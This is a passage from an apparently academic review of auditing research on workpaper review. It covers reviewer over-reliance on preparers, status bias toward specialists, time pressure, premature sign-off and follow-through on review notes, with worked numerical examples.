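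In Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis's experiment on the three memo forms, reviewers corrected much of the error. Preparers who wrote component memos had rated the weaknesses about 1.7 points more favourably than the other preparers. Among their reviewers, the gap shrank to about 0.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Experienced reviewers did most of the correcting. Among those who read component memos, the half with more experience of reviewing this kind of assessment gave a less favourable average rating (3.79) than the other half (5.03).

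But these reviewers had the same information about the client as the preparers, so they could check the memo against the original evidence. Even a very experienced partner can't do this with only a summary. The reviewers also rated their own experience, and the groups were small. The result supports giving difficult assessments to people who have reviewed many similar ones, as long as they also see the underlying evidence.

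Reviewers may also need to work out where the preparer has been careful. Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, studied preparers who differed in how much they emphasized avoiding errors in the conclusion versus the documentation. Reviewers' success at finding each kind of error depended on the combination of this emphasis, the reviewer's rank, and how sensitive the reviewer was to stylization. Reviewers' habitual ideas of what to look for sometimes helped them respond to the preparer's stylization and sometimes hindered them.

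A manager who reviews out of habit could miss more errors when the preparer knows that habit. Suppose Sam's draft has four documentation errors and four conclusion errors. Sam knows the manager cares about documentation, so Sam removes three of the documentation errors. If the manager normally finds 60% of documentation errors and 30% of conclusion errors, the manager will find an average of 1.8 of the remaining five, or 36%. A manager who guessed what Sam had done and looked harder at the conclusions, reversing those rates, would find 2.7, or 54%.

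Sam's effort still improved the file, since the first manager would have missed 4.4 errors in the original draft and misses 3.2 in the corrected one. Tailoring the file to the manager makes it worse only if Sam spends so much less time on the conclusions that the errors added there outnumber those the extra care removes elsewhere. But a low number of review notes could now mislead the firm, because the manager finds few errors partly by checking the parts Sam has already checked.

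Tan and Trotman warn that comparisons between ranks should take account of how preparers and reviewers respond to each other. When researchers give seniors and managers workpapers seeded with the same errors, no preparer has had the chance to remove the ones that a particular reviewer usually finds. In a firm, a manager known for asking about concepts may receive workpapers in which the conclusions are well argued but the arithmetic is careless. If the manager varied the questions from one workpaper to the next, preparers would find it harder to predict which errors the manager would miss.

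## When reviewers rely too much on the preparer

A reviewer's judgment of a memo can be influenced by who wrote it as well as by its wording. A manager usually knows who prepared a workpaper, and may have worked with that person for years or heard about them from colleagues. Using this knowledge makes sense, and the PCAOB's standard on supervision expects reviewers to consider a preparer's skill. But a manager who trusts a preparer may stop checking their work closely enough to find errors.

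### Justified reliance and over-reliance

A reviewer is justified in relying on a preparer when the preparer's record predicts the quality of the work and the reviewer uses that record to decide how much to check. The reviewer relies too much when they use the record as a substitute for checking.

Suppose a manager has four hours to review two workpapers, one prepared by a stronger senior and one by a weaker senior. The stronger senior's workpapers contain an error 10% of the time, and the weaker senior's 30% of the time. Each hour of checking finds half of the errors that remain. The table shows how many errors the manager would miss in 100 such pairs, which contain 40 errors in total.

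| Hours on the stronger senior's workpaper | Hours on the weaker senior's workpaper | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 4 | 11.9 |

Moving one hour to the weaker senior's workpaper is better than ignoring the seniors' records and treating the two alike, but moving both hours is worse, because then nobody looks for the ten errors in the stronger senior's work.

A firm can't use the number of errors its managers find to tell which of these they are doing. Suppose two seniors each make 20 errors a year, and managers find 30% of the errors of the senior they trust and 60% of the other's. The firm's files will show 6 errors for the trusted senior and 12 for the other, although the two are equally careful. The managers will take the files as proof that they were right to trust the first senior.

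To find out, the firm could have someone fully redo a random sample of both seniors' workpapers to learn their true error rates. It could also give managers the same faulty workpaper under different names. If managers missed the error more often under the trusted name, that would show over-reliance only if the seniors' true error rates were too similar to justify the difference in checking. Even with the best split in the table, the manager misses half of the stronger senior's errors and only an eighth of the weaker senior's.

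### Rating a memo with and without the name

Tan and Jamal (2001), in *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, ran a similar experiment with real teams of managers and seniors. Their firm had classified each participant as outstanding or average. The researchers paired every manager with one outstanding and one average senior. The manager then rated the quality of memos by each senior, first with the seniors' names on them and later without.

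Average managers rated memos by outstanding seniors above those by average seniors only when they could see the seniors' names. The names did not appear to influence outstanding managers.

The average managers rated the outstanding seniors' memos higher only when they knew who had written them. If those memos had been noticeably better, the managers should have preferred them without names too, so the seniors' reputations seem to have raised the ratings. The seniors may still have deserved those reputations for things a memo doesn't show, such as handling clients well or finishing on time.

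All the managers rated the memos with the names first, then without them. Managers who remembered their first ratings would tend to repeat them, which would have preserved the difference, so memory doesn't easily explain why it disappeared. But they may have read the memos less carefully the second time, and careless ratings can hide a real difference in quality. Having half the managers start without the names would have dealt with this problem. The experiment also measured how managers rated memos, which matters for appraisals and promotion, not how many errors they found.

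Paying more attention to the content may have protected the outstanding managers, or the experiment may have included too few of them to detect a small effect. Either way, firms can't give every review to an outstanding manager.

How seniors are classified also depends on who supervises them. Bol, Estep and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Tacit Knowledge in Auditor Expertise and Human Capital Development*, found that audit firms value inexperienced auditors' tacit knowledge (practical know-how picked up on the job), especially when their supervisors have more of it themselves. The same abilities could therefore earn Sam a better reputation under one manager than under another.

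### Why rotating reviewers isn't a simple remedy

Asare and McDaniel provide evidence against a general rule of rotating reviewers among preparers, which a firm might adopt to prevent misplaced trust. They compared reviewers who were familiar with the preparer to reviewers who were not, on a routine task and a complex one. They counted classification errors, such as putting a December delivery in the wrong year, and conclusion errors, such as deciding from the sample that the client's payables are complete when they aren't.

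Reviewers of unfamiliar preparers redid more of the work, as one would expect, since they had less reason to trust it. But they found no more classification errors than reviewers of familiar preparers. They found fewer conclusion errors on the complex task and no more or fewer on the routine task. A firm that rotated its reviewers on complex work could therefore pay for more hours of review and catch fewer wrong conclusions.

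Familiarity with the preparer did not help on every task. Reviewers of familiar preparers were more effective on the complex task than on the routine one, and the reverse was true for reviewers of unfamiliar preparers. A reviewer who knows how the preparer reasons, and where they tend to go wrong, may follow a difficult workpaper with less effort and have more attention left for its conclusion. A reviewer who doesn't know the preparer may use up that attention redoing individual items. On routine work, a reviewer who knows the preparer may relax. The results are compatible with these explanations but don't establish any of them.

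Rotating reviewers can still help in other ways, because it makes it harder for preparers to learn which errors a particular reviewer usually misses and brings in someone who may notice different things. On routine work, where unfamiliar reviewers did no worse, the main drawback would be the extra hours. On complex work, a firm could keep the reviewer who knows the preparer and ask an outsider to look at the few judgments that matter most.

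Hiding the preparer's name during a first reading would be a more direct remedy than rotation for the bias that Tan and Jamal found. The manager could rate the memo, then learn who wrote it and use what they know about that person to decide what else to check. This would work better in a large office than in a team of five, where the manager could probably guess the author.

### How well auditors know what their colleagues can do

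To match the amount of checking to the preparer's ability, a reviewer has to judge that ability fairly accurately, a problem Kennedy and Peecher took up in *Judging Auditors' Technical Knowledge* (1997). Later work by Han, Jamal and Tan, *Auditors' overconfidence in predicting the technical knowledge of superiors and subordinates* (2011), suggests that auditors tend to think too highly of both groups. A senior who overrates the manager may leave a difficult point for the manager to catch.

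In *Auditors' self-other agreement on perceived possession of expert attributes*, Abdolmohammadi (2008) asked auditors about 11 attributes that earlier research had linked to expertise. He found systematic biases in how they rated their superiors and subordinates, and some participants also seemed to overrate themselves. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with actual performance, because when self-ratings and colleagues' ratings disagree, it isn't clear which are wrong.

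In *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008) asked partners to predict whether managers or seniors would find specific errors, then compared the predictions with what managers and seniors had found in workpapers containing those errors. The partners were significantly overconfident in their subordinates. They predicted managers' performance more accurately than seniors', and were more accurate about mechanical errors than conceptual ones.

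Even moderate overconfidence in each reviewer can make a partner greatly underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose a partner believes that the senior and the manager each find 75% of errors, and that their misses are independent. The partner then expects about 6% of errors to get past both. If each actually finds 50%, which is about the usual rate for reviewers in experiments, 25% get past both. The partner has underestimated the remaining errors by a factor of four and may see little reason to look further.

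The partners were also no better at predicting whether subordinates would find frequent and important errors than rare and minor ones. This is surprising because they should have had more chances to learn about the frequent ones. Possibly, partners mostly hear about errors someone has caught. If a senior and a manager both miss an error and it never comes to light, the partner doesn't learn about it. However, Messier and colleagues measured partners' beliefs, and a partner who overrates a manager may still check the manager's work out of habit or because the rules require it.

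With experience, auditors seem to learn more about their colleagues in general than about particular people. Jamal and Tan (2001), in *Can Auditors Predict the Choices Made by Other Auditors?*, matched each manager with one top and one mediocre senior, as rated by their firm. Everyone predicted what other auditors would choose on two tasks, one more ambiguous than the other. Managers were no more accurate than seniors at predicting the choices of specific individuals, and top seniors were no more accurate than mediocre ones. When they predicted how many managers and seniors would choose a given option on the more ambiguous task, managers were the most accurate and mediocre seniors the least. On the less ambiguous task, the three groups were equally accurate.

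A manager may therefore have a good sense of how seniors usually handle a doubtful debt and still be no better than anyone else at guessing what Sam will do. Similarly, preparers need to know a particular reviewer's preferences to tailor their writing well to that reviewer, and Jamal and Tan found only limited support for the assumption that auditors know each other's preferences.

Firms could improve these judgments by telling reviewers how well their colleagues perform. The first of two studies in *Improving Assessments of Another Auditor's Competence* found that seniors start from different reference points when they judge colleagues they know and colleagues they don't. In the second, feedback about the individual reduced overconfidence about a colleague the assessor had worked with, but not about an unfamiliar one. Feedback about a group's average performance did reduce overconfidence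 about an unfamiliar colleague.

One plausible reason is that people start from their idea of a typical auditor when they judge a stranger, so correcting that idea helps. If a partner has never met the manager on an audit, the firm could tell the partner that managers find about half of the errors in tests like this one. If the partner has worked with the manager for years, the firm would need that manager's own results, which it could get by testing its managers on workpapers with planted errors.

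### When a reviewer tries to correct for bias

Reviewers who have a specific reason to distrust a preparer's judgment can't necessarily correct for it. Frank and Hoffman (2015), in *How Audit Reviewers Respond to an Audit Preparer's Affective Bias*, studied what reviewers do when they learn that a preparer likes or dislikes a client's controller. This appears to be the research that Bloomberg BNA described.

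According to the American Accounting Association's *Audit reviews aren't as effective as generally thought*, the participants were 119 managers and senior managers from two of the four largest firms, with an average of 9.37 years of experience. They reviewed a senior's judgment about an electronics manufacturer's inventory. A competitor had developed a prototype that might be technically better and would sell for about 20% less. If the inventory had lost value as a result, the company would need to write it down, meaning lower its value in the accounts.

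Half of the participants read that the senior recommended no write-down, and the other half read that the senior recommended a $1.2 million write-down. Some participants in each half also learned how the senior felt about the controller, whom the senior knew from another company. The senior who recommended no write-down had really liked the controller, and the senior who recommended $1.2 million had found the controller arrogant and unpleasant. The table shows the average write-down each group of reviewers recommended.

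| Senior's recommendation | Reviewers who didn't know the senior's feelings | Reviewers who knew them |
|---|---|---|
| No write-down | $119,200 | $42,000 |
| $1.2 million | $183,103 | $357,333 |

Learning about the feelings that might bias the senior moved reviewers closer to the senior's answer. The senior's two possible recommendations were $1.2 million apart. Among reviewers who didn't know about the feelings, the average answers for the two recommendations differed by about $64,000, or 5% of that gap. Among reviewers who knew, they differed by about $315,000, or 26%.

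The reviewers probably knew about the bias. In a supplementary test of 40 experienced auditors, 38 thought there was some chance that a preparer's feelings would make a judgment more favourable or unfavourable than the evidence warranted, and 27 put that chance at 50% or more.

Frank and Hoffman attribute the result to an "ironic rebound effect". When people try to ignore something, part of the mind keeps checking whether they are still using it, which keeps it in their thoughts. Jurors told to disregard evidence can end up paying more attention to it. Similarly, a manager who tries to discount the senior's $1.2 million may keep returning to that number.

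The researchers also suggest that the reviewer may come to share the senior's feelings. The experiment can't fully separate this from the rebound effect, because the senior who liked the controller always recommended no write-down and the one who disliked the controller always recommended a large one. It would help to add a condition in which the senior liked the controller but still recommended a $1.2 million write-down. Reviewers would have no reason to discount that recommendation as favouritism, so there should be no rebound. If their write-downs were still lower than those of reviewers who didn't know the senior's feelings, the liking itself would be the more likely cause.

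Some reviewers may also have treated the senior's opinion of the controller as evidence about the client. Frank and Hoffman tried to prevent this by placing the senior's earlier relationship with the controller at a different company and describing the client's staff as competent. But a reviewer could reasonably think that a controller who was difficult in one job might be difficult in the next.

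Hoffman suggests that reviewers who learn of a preparer's feelings should ask what the preparer would probably have concluded from the evidence in the workpapers alone. She and Frank had not tested this, and the reviewer would still have to undo the bias mentally. A firm could use the same information earlier, by giving the inventory work to someone who has no history with the controller.

### Status and competence

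Auditors often rely on specialists, such as property valuers and actuaries, whose technical work they can't fully check. They have to judge the specialist's competence, and may mistake social standing for skill. *Does Status Equal Substance?* (Gold, Kadous and Leiby, 2022) tested this with 170 auditors from four firms in the Netherlands, who averaged 8.2 years of experience.

The auditors evaluated the discount rate a client had used to value its investment properties. A discount rate converts future income into a value today, and a lower rate gives a higher value. Here, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the rate changed the properties' value by 2.2%. The client wanted a low rate of 4.7%, and a valuation specialist from the audit firm had written a memo about it.

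All participants read that the specialist had a normal work history and about as much experience as they did. Some also read that the specialist sat on the board of a well-known charity, attended social events with national politicians and businesspeople, was very self-confident, and usually spoke first in groups. The researchers chose these details because 53 auditors in a separate survey had rated them as good signs of status but much poorer signs of technical knowledge.

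Participants who read the extra details rated the specialist as more competent and more influential. After later receiving another piece of information about the specialist, they recognised that status affected how much they relied on the specialist, but not how competent they thought the specialist was. Auditing standards may encourage auditors to confuse status with competence, because the standards tell them to consider a specialist's standing among peers when judging competence.

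An auditor who thinks too highly of a specialist does not necessarily accept bad work. The researchers varied the specialist's memo as well as the specialist's status. In one version the specialist accepted the client's rate with good reasons, in another accepted it with weak reasons, and in a third rejected it with good reasons. The researchers expected auditors to overlook weak reasons from a high-status specialist, but found no sign of this. In a second experiment, auditors who saw poor work found the high-status specialist less credible than the moderate-status one.

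A specialist's high status even made auditors more willing to challenge the client. When the specialist rejected the client's rate, auditors working with a high-status specialist chose higher rates, which were less favourable to the client. The researchers attribute this to the specialist's perceived influence, which would make an awkward disagreement easier to defend. The auditors weren't especially deferential in general. When the specialist had accepted the client's rate, 59% of auditors still put it outside the range they considered reasonable.

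The weak memo had visible faults, however. The specialist reported no independent analysis, mentioned two important factors without quantifying them, and did not explain some unusual adjustments in the client's model. An auditor could notice these faults without knowing much about valuation. A well-written memo that rested on a bad assumption would be a harder test, because the auditor would have less to go on besides the specialist's reputation.

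Auditors confused status with competence only when nothing prompted them to separate the two, so a firm could ask about each separately on the form auditors use to evaluate specialists. One question could cover qualifications and previous work in valuation, and another the specialist's standing in the firm. Auditors would then at least have to give a reason other than the specialist's connections for trusting the numbers.

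### Trusting the preparer too little

Reviewers can also reject good work because it looks unfamiliar. Large American firms have set up central teams that carry out standard procedures for several audits at once. The core team, meaning the auditors assigned to a particular client, doesn't supervise this work but has to review and finalise the central team's conclusions. *The Effects of Core Audit Teams' Review of Centralized Audit Teams' Work* (2023), a Virginia Tech dissertation, reports an experiment in which reviewers were more likely to disagree with those conclusions when the central team's procedures differed in kind or extent from those the core team had used in earlier audits.

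The dissertation also tested whether reviewers would side with a client who complained that the central team had asked for too much evidence. It found marginal evidence that reviewers were instead more likely to agree with the central team when the client complained. Perhaps they took the complaint as a sign that the team had been thorough.

More disagreement may be justified, because a core team that has audited a client for years may know that a standard procedure misses something about its business. To show that reviewers trust central teams too little, an experiment would need some cases where the central team's conclusion is known to be right and others where it is known to be wrong. Reviewers who judged the work on its merits would disagree mainly when the conclusion was wrong, no matter how unfamiliar the procedures were.

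Suppose Sam joins a central team and tests a client's 25 largest payments after year end. The previous year, the core team tested 60 payments chosen at random. The core team's manager sees that Sam tested fewer and asks for 35 more. If Sam's 25 payments covered 90% of the money paid and last year's 60 covered only 40%, the manager may be using the client's and the firm's time to enlarge a sample that was already better than last year's. Asking what share of the money each sample covered would give the manager a better reason to accept or reject Sam's work.

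## How time pressure and workload affect review

Reviewers need enough time to check work properly, even when they know which errors to look for and whose work to check most closely. Auditors run short of time for three reasons. A time budget limits the hours they may charge to a task. A deadline sets the date they must finish by. Workload pressure arises when they have many clients at once and must divide their hours among them. Most studies of these pressures test preparers, and only a few test reviewers.

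### Budgets and deadlines

Margheim, Kelley and Pattison (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, point out that auditors can get around a budget by working in their own time. An auditor with 20 budgeted hours and two weeks to test the payables can work 26 hours, record 20 on the time sheet and still do the whole test. Auditors can't get around a deadline this way, because leaving hours off the time sheet doesn't extend it.

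A firm can revise a budget but can seldom move a client's filing date. In interviews described in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017), clients' staff said they could also pressure auditors by setting earlier deadlines or holding back evidence, and that this could lead auditors to cut corners.

Margheim and colleagues asked 135 senior and staff auditors to read about an upcoming audit of a small software company. In some versions of the case, the budget was 20% smaller than the year before. In others, the client had brought its deadline forward, leaving 20% less time. The participants estimated how likely the auditors in the case were to behave in various ways. The table shows the 61 seniors' estimates for the senior in the case.

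| Average estimated chance that the senior would | Neither cut | Earlier deadline | Smaller budget | Both cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be highly effective | 87% | 76% | 74% | 48% |
| Underreport hours | 42% | 31% | 68% | 52% |
| Sign off a step prematurely | 24% | 38% | 36% | 44% |
| Review documents superficially | 26% | 47% | 50% | 60% |
| Accept a weak explanation from the client | 23% | 48% | 55% | 61% |

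The smaller budget made the seniors expect more underreporting of hours, but the earlier deadline did not, which makes sense because hiding hours doesn't help anyone meet a deadline. The differences in premature sign-off were not statistically significant for the senior. Each column is based on answers from only 13 to 19 people, who were guessing what someone else would do. People may be more candid about a fictional colleague than about themselves, but their guesses may also be wrong.

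Deadlines may matter more for review than budgets do. Seniors do the first review of staff work. In Kelly, Margheim and Pattison's *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, seniors reported facing deadline pressure more often than budget pressure, and most found deadline pressure more stressful. Staff auditors reported facing the two about equally often.

### How preparers respond to less time

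Many researchers expect performance to improve at first as time pressure rises and then get worse, following an inverted U. People can cope by working faster or by using less information. Using less information helps if they ignore only what is irrelevant, but does harm if they ignore evidence that matters.

McDaniel (1990) tested auditors on an inventory task in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*. According to Pietsch and Messier, greater time pressure made the auditors more efficient but less effective. For example, suppose Sam finds six of ten errors in four hours, or 1.5 an hour. With only two hours, Sam finds four, or 2 an hour. A firm that tracks only hours would count this as an improvement, even though Sam leaves six errors in the file instead of four.

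McDaniel also varied how much structure auditors got from the audit program, the list of steps to perform. More structure helped when pressure was low, but effectiveness fell under higher pressure whether the program was structured or not. Detailed instructions may therefore not keep audits effective when auditors have too little time to follow them. McDaniel argued that even the lowest level of pressure in a normal audit is already at the top of the inverted U, so any added pressure makes performance worse.

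Glover (1997), in *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing*, found that time pressure could also help. It reduced the dilution effect in his experiment, while accountability did not significantly reduce it. Pietsch and Messier attribute this to auditors concentrating on the more relevant information. But tests of the dilution effect include facts that participants ought to ignore, so they favour people who leave things out. Margheim and colleagues report that in Choo (1995), moderate pressure led auditors to ignore irrelevant information, but higher pressure led them to ignore relevant information too.

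Pietsch and Messier report that Braun (2000) found a similar problem. Auditors under time pressure focused on the number and size of misstatements and paid less attention to signs that they might be fraudulent. Suppose Sam finds three unrecorded bills totalling $9,000, all held back by the same client employee on the last day of the year. In a hurry, Sam might note that $9,000 is far below the tolerable error and move on, and a reviewer who sees only the total would have no reason to ask about the employee.

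In *The Effect of Accountability and Time Budgets on Auditors' Testing Strategies*, Asare, Trompeter and Wright (2000) also gave some of the auditors in their accountability experiment a time budget. The auditors could test five possible causes of an unexpected rise in a client's gross margin. Those with a time budget ran fewer tests in total and per cause, but tested as many causes as those without one. Testing more causes was what helped auditors find the right one, so the budget mostly cut work that mattered less on this task. A time budget might do more harm when the first test of the true cause is misleading and only a second or third test would reveal that cause.

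Asare and colleagues found no interaction between accountability and the time budget, so expecting a review didn't protect auditors from the budget's effect. A firm therefore can't assume that telling auditors their work will be reviewed will make up for hours it has cut.

The harm from time pressure also depends on the task. Bowrin and King (2010, *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*) ran a field experiment with 63 public accountants on two audit tasks of different complexity. More time pressure made the accountants less effective on both tasks, but by different amounts. A firm that needs to save ten hours should therefore look for the task that would suffer least from the cut, rather than cutting time equally from every task. Bowrin and King caution that they did not recruit firms and auditors at random and that their measure of complexity was imperfect.

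They didn't find an inverted U either. Their explanation, according to Pietsch and Messier, is that auditors already feel pressure from having to justify their work, so even moderate time pressure is too much. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Asare and colleagues' experiment, in which accountability and a time budget had separate effects.

A smaller experiment shows how the choice of incentive can affect the result. Arnold, Hayne and colleagues (1997), in *Accountants and Time Pressure*, paid 20 students to set materiality levels for several companies. When the students also lost a dollar for every minute they took, their average error rose from 24.8% to 32.0%. But each extra percentage point of error cost them at most 50 cents, so they came out ahead if they gave up a point of accuracy to save a minute. They may have chosen to be less accurate than they could have been. Auditors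 whose firm rewards them for staying within budget face a similar trade-off, though a serious mistake could cost them far more.

Warning auditors early about time pressure can help. Pietsch and Messier report that Low and Tan (2011) told some auditors about a time constraint during planning for an inventory test. These auditors did better than those who had no warning because they spent more time on the most effective tests, not because they worked faster. An experiment that imposes a time limit without warning may therefore exaggerate the harm from a filing date that auditors have known about for a year.

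The effect of time pressure also depends on who caused it. In an experiment by Bennett and Hatfield (2017), also described by Pietsch and Messier, auditors who faced a tight deadline because of their own delay judged weaknesses in a client's controls to be less serious. They also sampled fewer items and tolerated more errors when they tested whether the client had fixed the weaknesses. Auditors who were just as short of time through no fault of their own didn't do the same, so lack of time alone can't explain the results. A reviewer could ask when the preparer started the work as well as how long it took.

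Pressure doesn't always stop preparers from raising problems. In *Staff auditor reporting decisions under time deadline pressure*, 67 accounting students stood in for staff auditors. Most reported information about a debatable materiality issue, regardless of deadline pressure or their senior's preference. Reporting may be easier for students than for staff auditors, because students won't have to work late to resolve the issue.

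### Signing for work that nobody did

Premature sign-off means signing a step in the audit program as complete without finishing it. It undermines review because the reviewer takes the signature as evidence that someone did the work.

Surveys from the 1970s and 1990s found that many auditors had signed off work prematurely. Arnold, Hayne and colleagues cite a 1978 survey by Rhode in which 60% of respondents admitted doing so because of time pressure. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) collects later figures. Raghunathan (1991) found that about 58% of auditors had signed off prematurely at some point in their career. McNair (1991) surveyed 150 staff accountants, of whom 20.7% admitted it. Reckers and colleagues (1997) found that 78% had done it at least once in the previous year.

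These figures don't show a trend. The 58% and the 78% must come from different kinds of auditors or different questions, because the share who did something last year can't exceed the share who have ever done it. None of the figures shows how many signatures in a typical file are false, because someone who skipped one step in a year counts the same as someone who skipped fifty. The surveys also predate today's electronic files and the American audit reforms that followed the Enron scandal, so they are good evidence that the practice was common, but not of how common it is now.

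McNair's respondents more often admitted to behaviour that their firms punished lightly or not at all. About 63% had underreported their hours, which carried no penalty, and 60% had accepted a weak explanation from a client, which could lead to counselling. Only about a third admitted to a superficial review and a fifth to premature sign-off, both of which could lead to dismissal. The threat of dismissal may have deterred them from doing these things, or only from admitting them.

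*Auditor time budget pressure* (1996) reports that practising auditors engaged in this kind of behaviour much more often as budgets became nearly unattainable. If so, a cut that may do little harm when a budget is comfortable could do a lot when it is already tight.

Underreporting hours can turn a tight budget into an impossible one. If Sam works 26 hours on a test and reports 20, the person planning next year's audit sees only the 20 and may budget 18. Sam would then have to hide eight hours instead of six, and may eventually start skipping steps. Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues describe this link between underreporting and skipping steps, but their survey of 200 partners and managers in seven European countries only partly supports it. Respondents thought that an auditor with a history of missing budgets was more likely to underreport hours, but not more likely to sign off prematurely.

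Reviewers are unlikely to catch a false sign-off by reading the workpaper. Suppose Sam signs for checking 40 payments but checks only 25, and two of the 15 skipped payments belong to the wrong year. The workpaper looks the same as if Sam had checked all 40. If the manager selects five of the 40 at random to compare with their invoices, the chance of including at least one of the two wrong payments is about 24%. Even after finding one, the manager may think Sam misread the invoice rather than never opened it.

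Supervisors who detect a false sign-off may be lenient about it. Pietsch and Messier report that supervisors were less likely to tell the firm about one when the staff member had been under high rather than low budget pressure (Hyatt and Taylor, 2013). When supervisors did report one, formal discipline was less likely if the audit had a tight budget (Hyatt and Prawitt, 2011). This leniency may be fair to an overworked junior, but it lowers the expected penalty when budgets are tight, which is when staff are most tempted to sign off falsely.

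Some firms might do better without time budgets. In a study summarised by the American Accounting Association, auditors without budgets worked about the same number of hours and finished as promptly as auditors with budgets, and said they felt freer to collect additional evidence. Perhaps the hours didn't rise because auditors with budgets were already working the extra hours. The study doesn't establish whether the additional evidence led auditors to find more errors.

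### How reviewers respond

Audit managers don't seem to plan shorter reviews when time is short. In *The effects of the planning memorandum, time pressure and individual auditor characteristics*, Bamber and Bylinski (1987) gave an audit case to 73 managers from ten large firms and asked how much time they would spend reviewing workpapers. Time pressure made no significant difference to their estimates. Bamber and Bylinski also varied which areas the planning memo identified as critical, and this did affect how managers directed their review.

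The managers were estimating review time for a hypothetical audit, before anyone had missed a deadline. Someone who plans 30 hours of review in October may have only 15 by March. Arnold, Hayne and colleagues contrast this study with one by Kermis and Mahapatra (1985), in which participants cut an audit's time budget by a certain percentage when told to. Perhaps managers cut planned time when told to, but not just because they read that time is short. Even if they spend every planned hour, they may read less carefully when they are tired.

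Reviewers under pressure may change how they review. Agoglia, Brazel and colleagues (2010), in *How Do Audit Workpaper Reviewers Cope with the Conflicting Pressures*, first surveyed reviewers, who considered in-person review more effective and electronic review more convenient. They then varied workload pressure and the risk of misstatement in an experiment. Workload pressure made reviewers more likely to choose electronic review when the risk was low, but when it was high they chose to meet the preparer regardless of workload.

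Reviewers can sensibly save time on low-risk work if the team has judged the risk correctly, but preparers save time on the same work. Coram, Ng and Woodliff tested this in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement*, and Pietsch and Messier report that auditors under time pressure left sample items untested only when the risk was low. Preparers may also be less careful when they expect electronic review. A busy team could therefore weaken both the testing and the review of the same accounts.

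Suppose 5% of low-risk accounts and 30% of high-risk accounts contain an error. Normally, the preparer catches 60% of the errors and the manager catches half of the rest, so 20% get past both. When the team is busy, the preparer catches only 40% of the errors in low-risk accounts and the manager catches 30% of the rest, so 42% get past both. The team then misses errors in 2.1 of every 100 low-risk accounts instead of 1, which is still fewer than the 6 in every 100 high-risk accounts. But if the team mistakes a high-risk account for a low-risk one, the chance of missing an error in it rises from 6% to 12.6%. A second opinion on the risk rating could therefore be more useful than another hour on an account already rated as high-risk.

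Agoglia and colleagues measured which form of review people chose, and Bamber and Bylinski measured planned hours, so neither result shows how much worse a busy reviewer is at finding errors. The effect may also depend on the kind of pressure. Perry (2015) suggests in a dissertation that time pressure can improve auditors' judgment while workload pressure does not, but the workload results were not consistently significant.

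### Evidence from real audits

Researchers can look in public records for signs of hurried review. *Audit Engagement Review* uses 1,875 audit reports on American listed companies for financial years ending between December 2017 and December 2018. Regulators had just changed the required format, so auditors couldn't copy the previous year's report. About 8% of the reports contained at least one error, either major, such as a missing firm signature, or minor, such as a spelling mistake.

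Errors were more common when auditors finished close to the filing deadline. On average, they finished about ten days before it. When they finished one standard deviation closer to the deadline, the odds of an error were about 15% higher, which would take the error rate from about 8% to a little over 9%. The researchers found no significant link with busy season, the months when many clients' audits fall due together, but about 90% of the audits took place then, which left few others for comparison.

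Companies whose audit reports contained errors had about three times the odds of later making an out-of-period adjustment, the least serious kind of correction, which fixes an old mistake in the current year's figures. Errors were not significantly linked to the two more serious kinds, in which a company changes accounts it has already published. The study therefore doesn't show that an error in an audit report is a sign that reviewers have missed something large.

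Korean law requires firms to disclose more about who did the work. Heo, Kwon and Tan, in *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, studied 1,016 audits from 2014 using the hours each rank worked and the fieldwork dates. They counted a day as busy for a firm if more than 20% of its clients had fieldwork under way, and used these days to identify each firm's busy season. They classified an audit as busy-season if at least 70% of its fieldwork fell in that season.

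Companies audited in busy season had more misstatements. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting adjustments a statistical model can't explain by the company's ordinary activity. Senior auditors (including managers) spent fewer hours on these audits, but the hours of junior auditors, engagement partners and review partners did not change.

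Audit quality fell less where senior and junior auditors did a larger share of the year-end work, but not where review partners did. One explanation is that a partner can't find evidence that an overstretched team never collected. Doing more of the work before the year end also reduced the fall in quality, but firms did not do more early work for their busy-season audits.

If published accounts contain more errors when teams are busy, it could mean that reviewers miss more errors or that teams make more, because an error reaches the accounts only if someone makes it and everyone else misses it. Suppose a team normally makes ten errors and its reviewers miss half, leaving five. If pressure leads the team to make 14 errors and reviewers still miss half, seven remain. Seven also remain if the team still makes ten and reviewers miss 70%. Public records show seven errors in both cases, so we can't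 tell from them which one happened.

The recorded hours also don't settle whether heavy workloads weaken review. The Korean data combine seniors and managers, who do both testing and review, so a fall in their hours could mean less testing or less review. Review partners' hours held steady, but the partners may have read less carefully. If auditors underreport their time most in busy season, some of the apparent fall in seniors' and managers' hours may not be real.

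The client can also cause both the time pressure and the errors. A company with disorganised records takes longer to audit, so its auditors finish closer to the deadline, and its accounts are more likely to be wrong even when the auditors aren't rushed. Researchers can adjust for a client's losses, debts and known control weaknesses, but not for everything that makes an audit difficult.

An experiment could isolate the effect of workload on reviewers by giving managers the same workpaper, seeded with errors, and randomly assigning each manager a workload. Half might have one other file to review that afternoon, and the other half six.

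## What happens after the reviewer comments

When a reviewer finds an error, someone still has to correct it. Suppose the senior reviewing Sam's search for unrecorded liabilities writes a review note asking when a supplier's goods arrived. Sam has to find the delivery record, work out which year the purchase belongs to, change the $194,318 total if necessary, and reply. Auditors call this "closing" the note. Sam could also close it without looking anything up, by replying that the goods arrived in December, and the senior might not be able to tell.

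Poor follow-through can waste much of a reviewer's work. If reviewers find 50% of the errors and preparers properly correct 70% of those, review removes 35% of the errors. Raising the detection rate to 60% would bring that to 42%, while raising the correction rate to 90% would bring it to 45%. Most review experiments end when the reviewer hands in the notes, so they measure detection but not correction.

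### Late reviews and the wording of notes

In *Closing the Loop*, Lambert and Agoglia (2011) describe an experiment on how audit staff close review notes. They varied whether the review was timely or delayed and how the reviewer explained the reason for each request. Staff put in significantly less effort when the review was delayed. When it was timely, the wording of the reason significantly affected both their effort and their performance.

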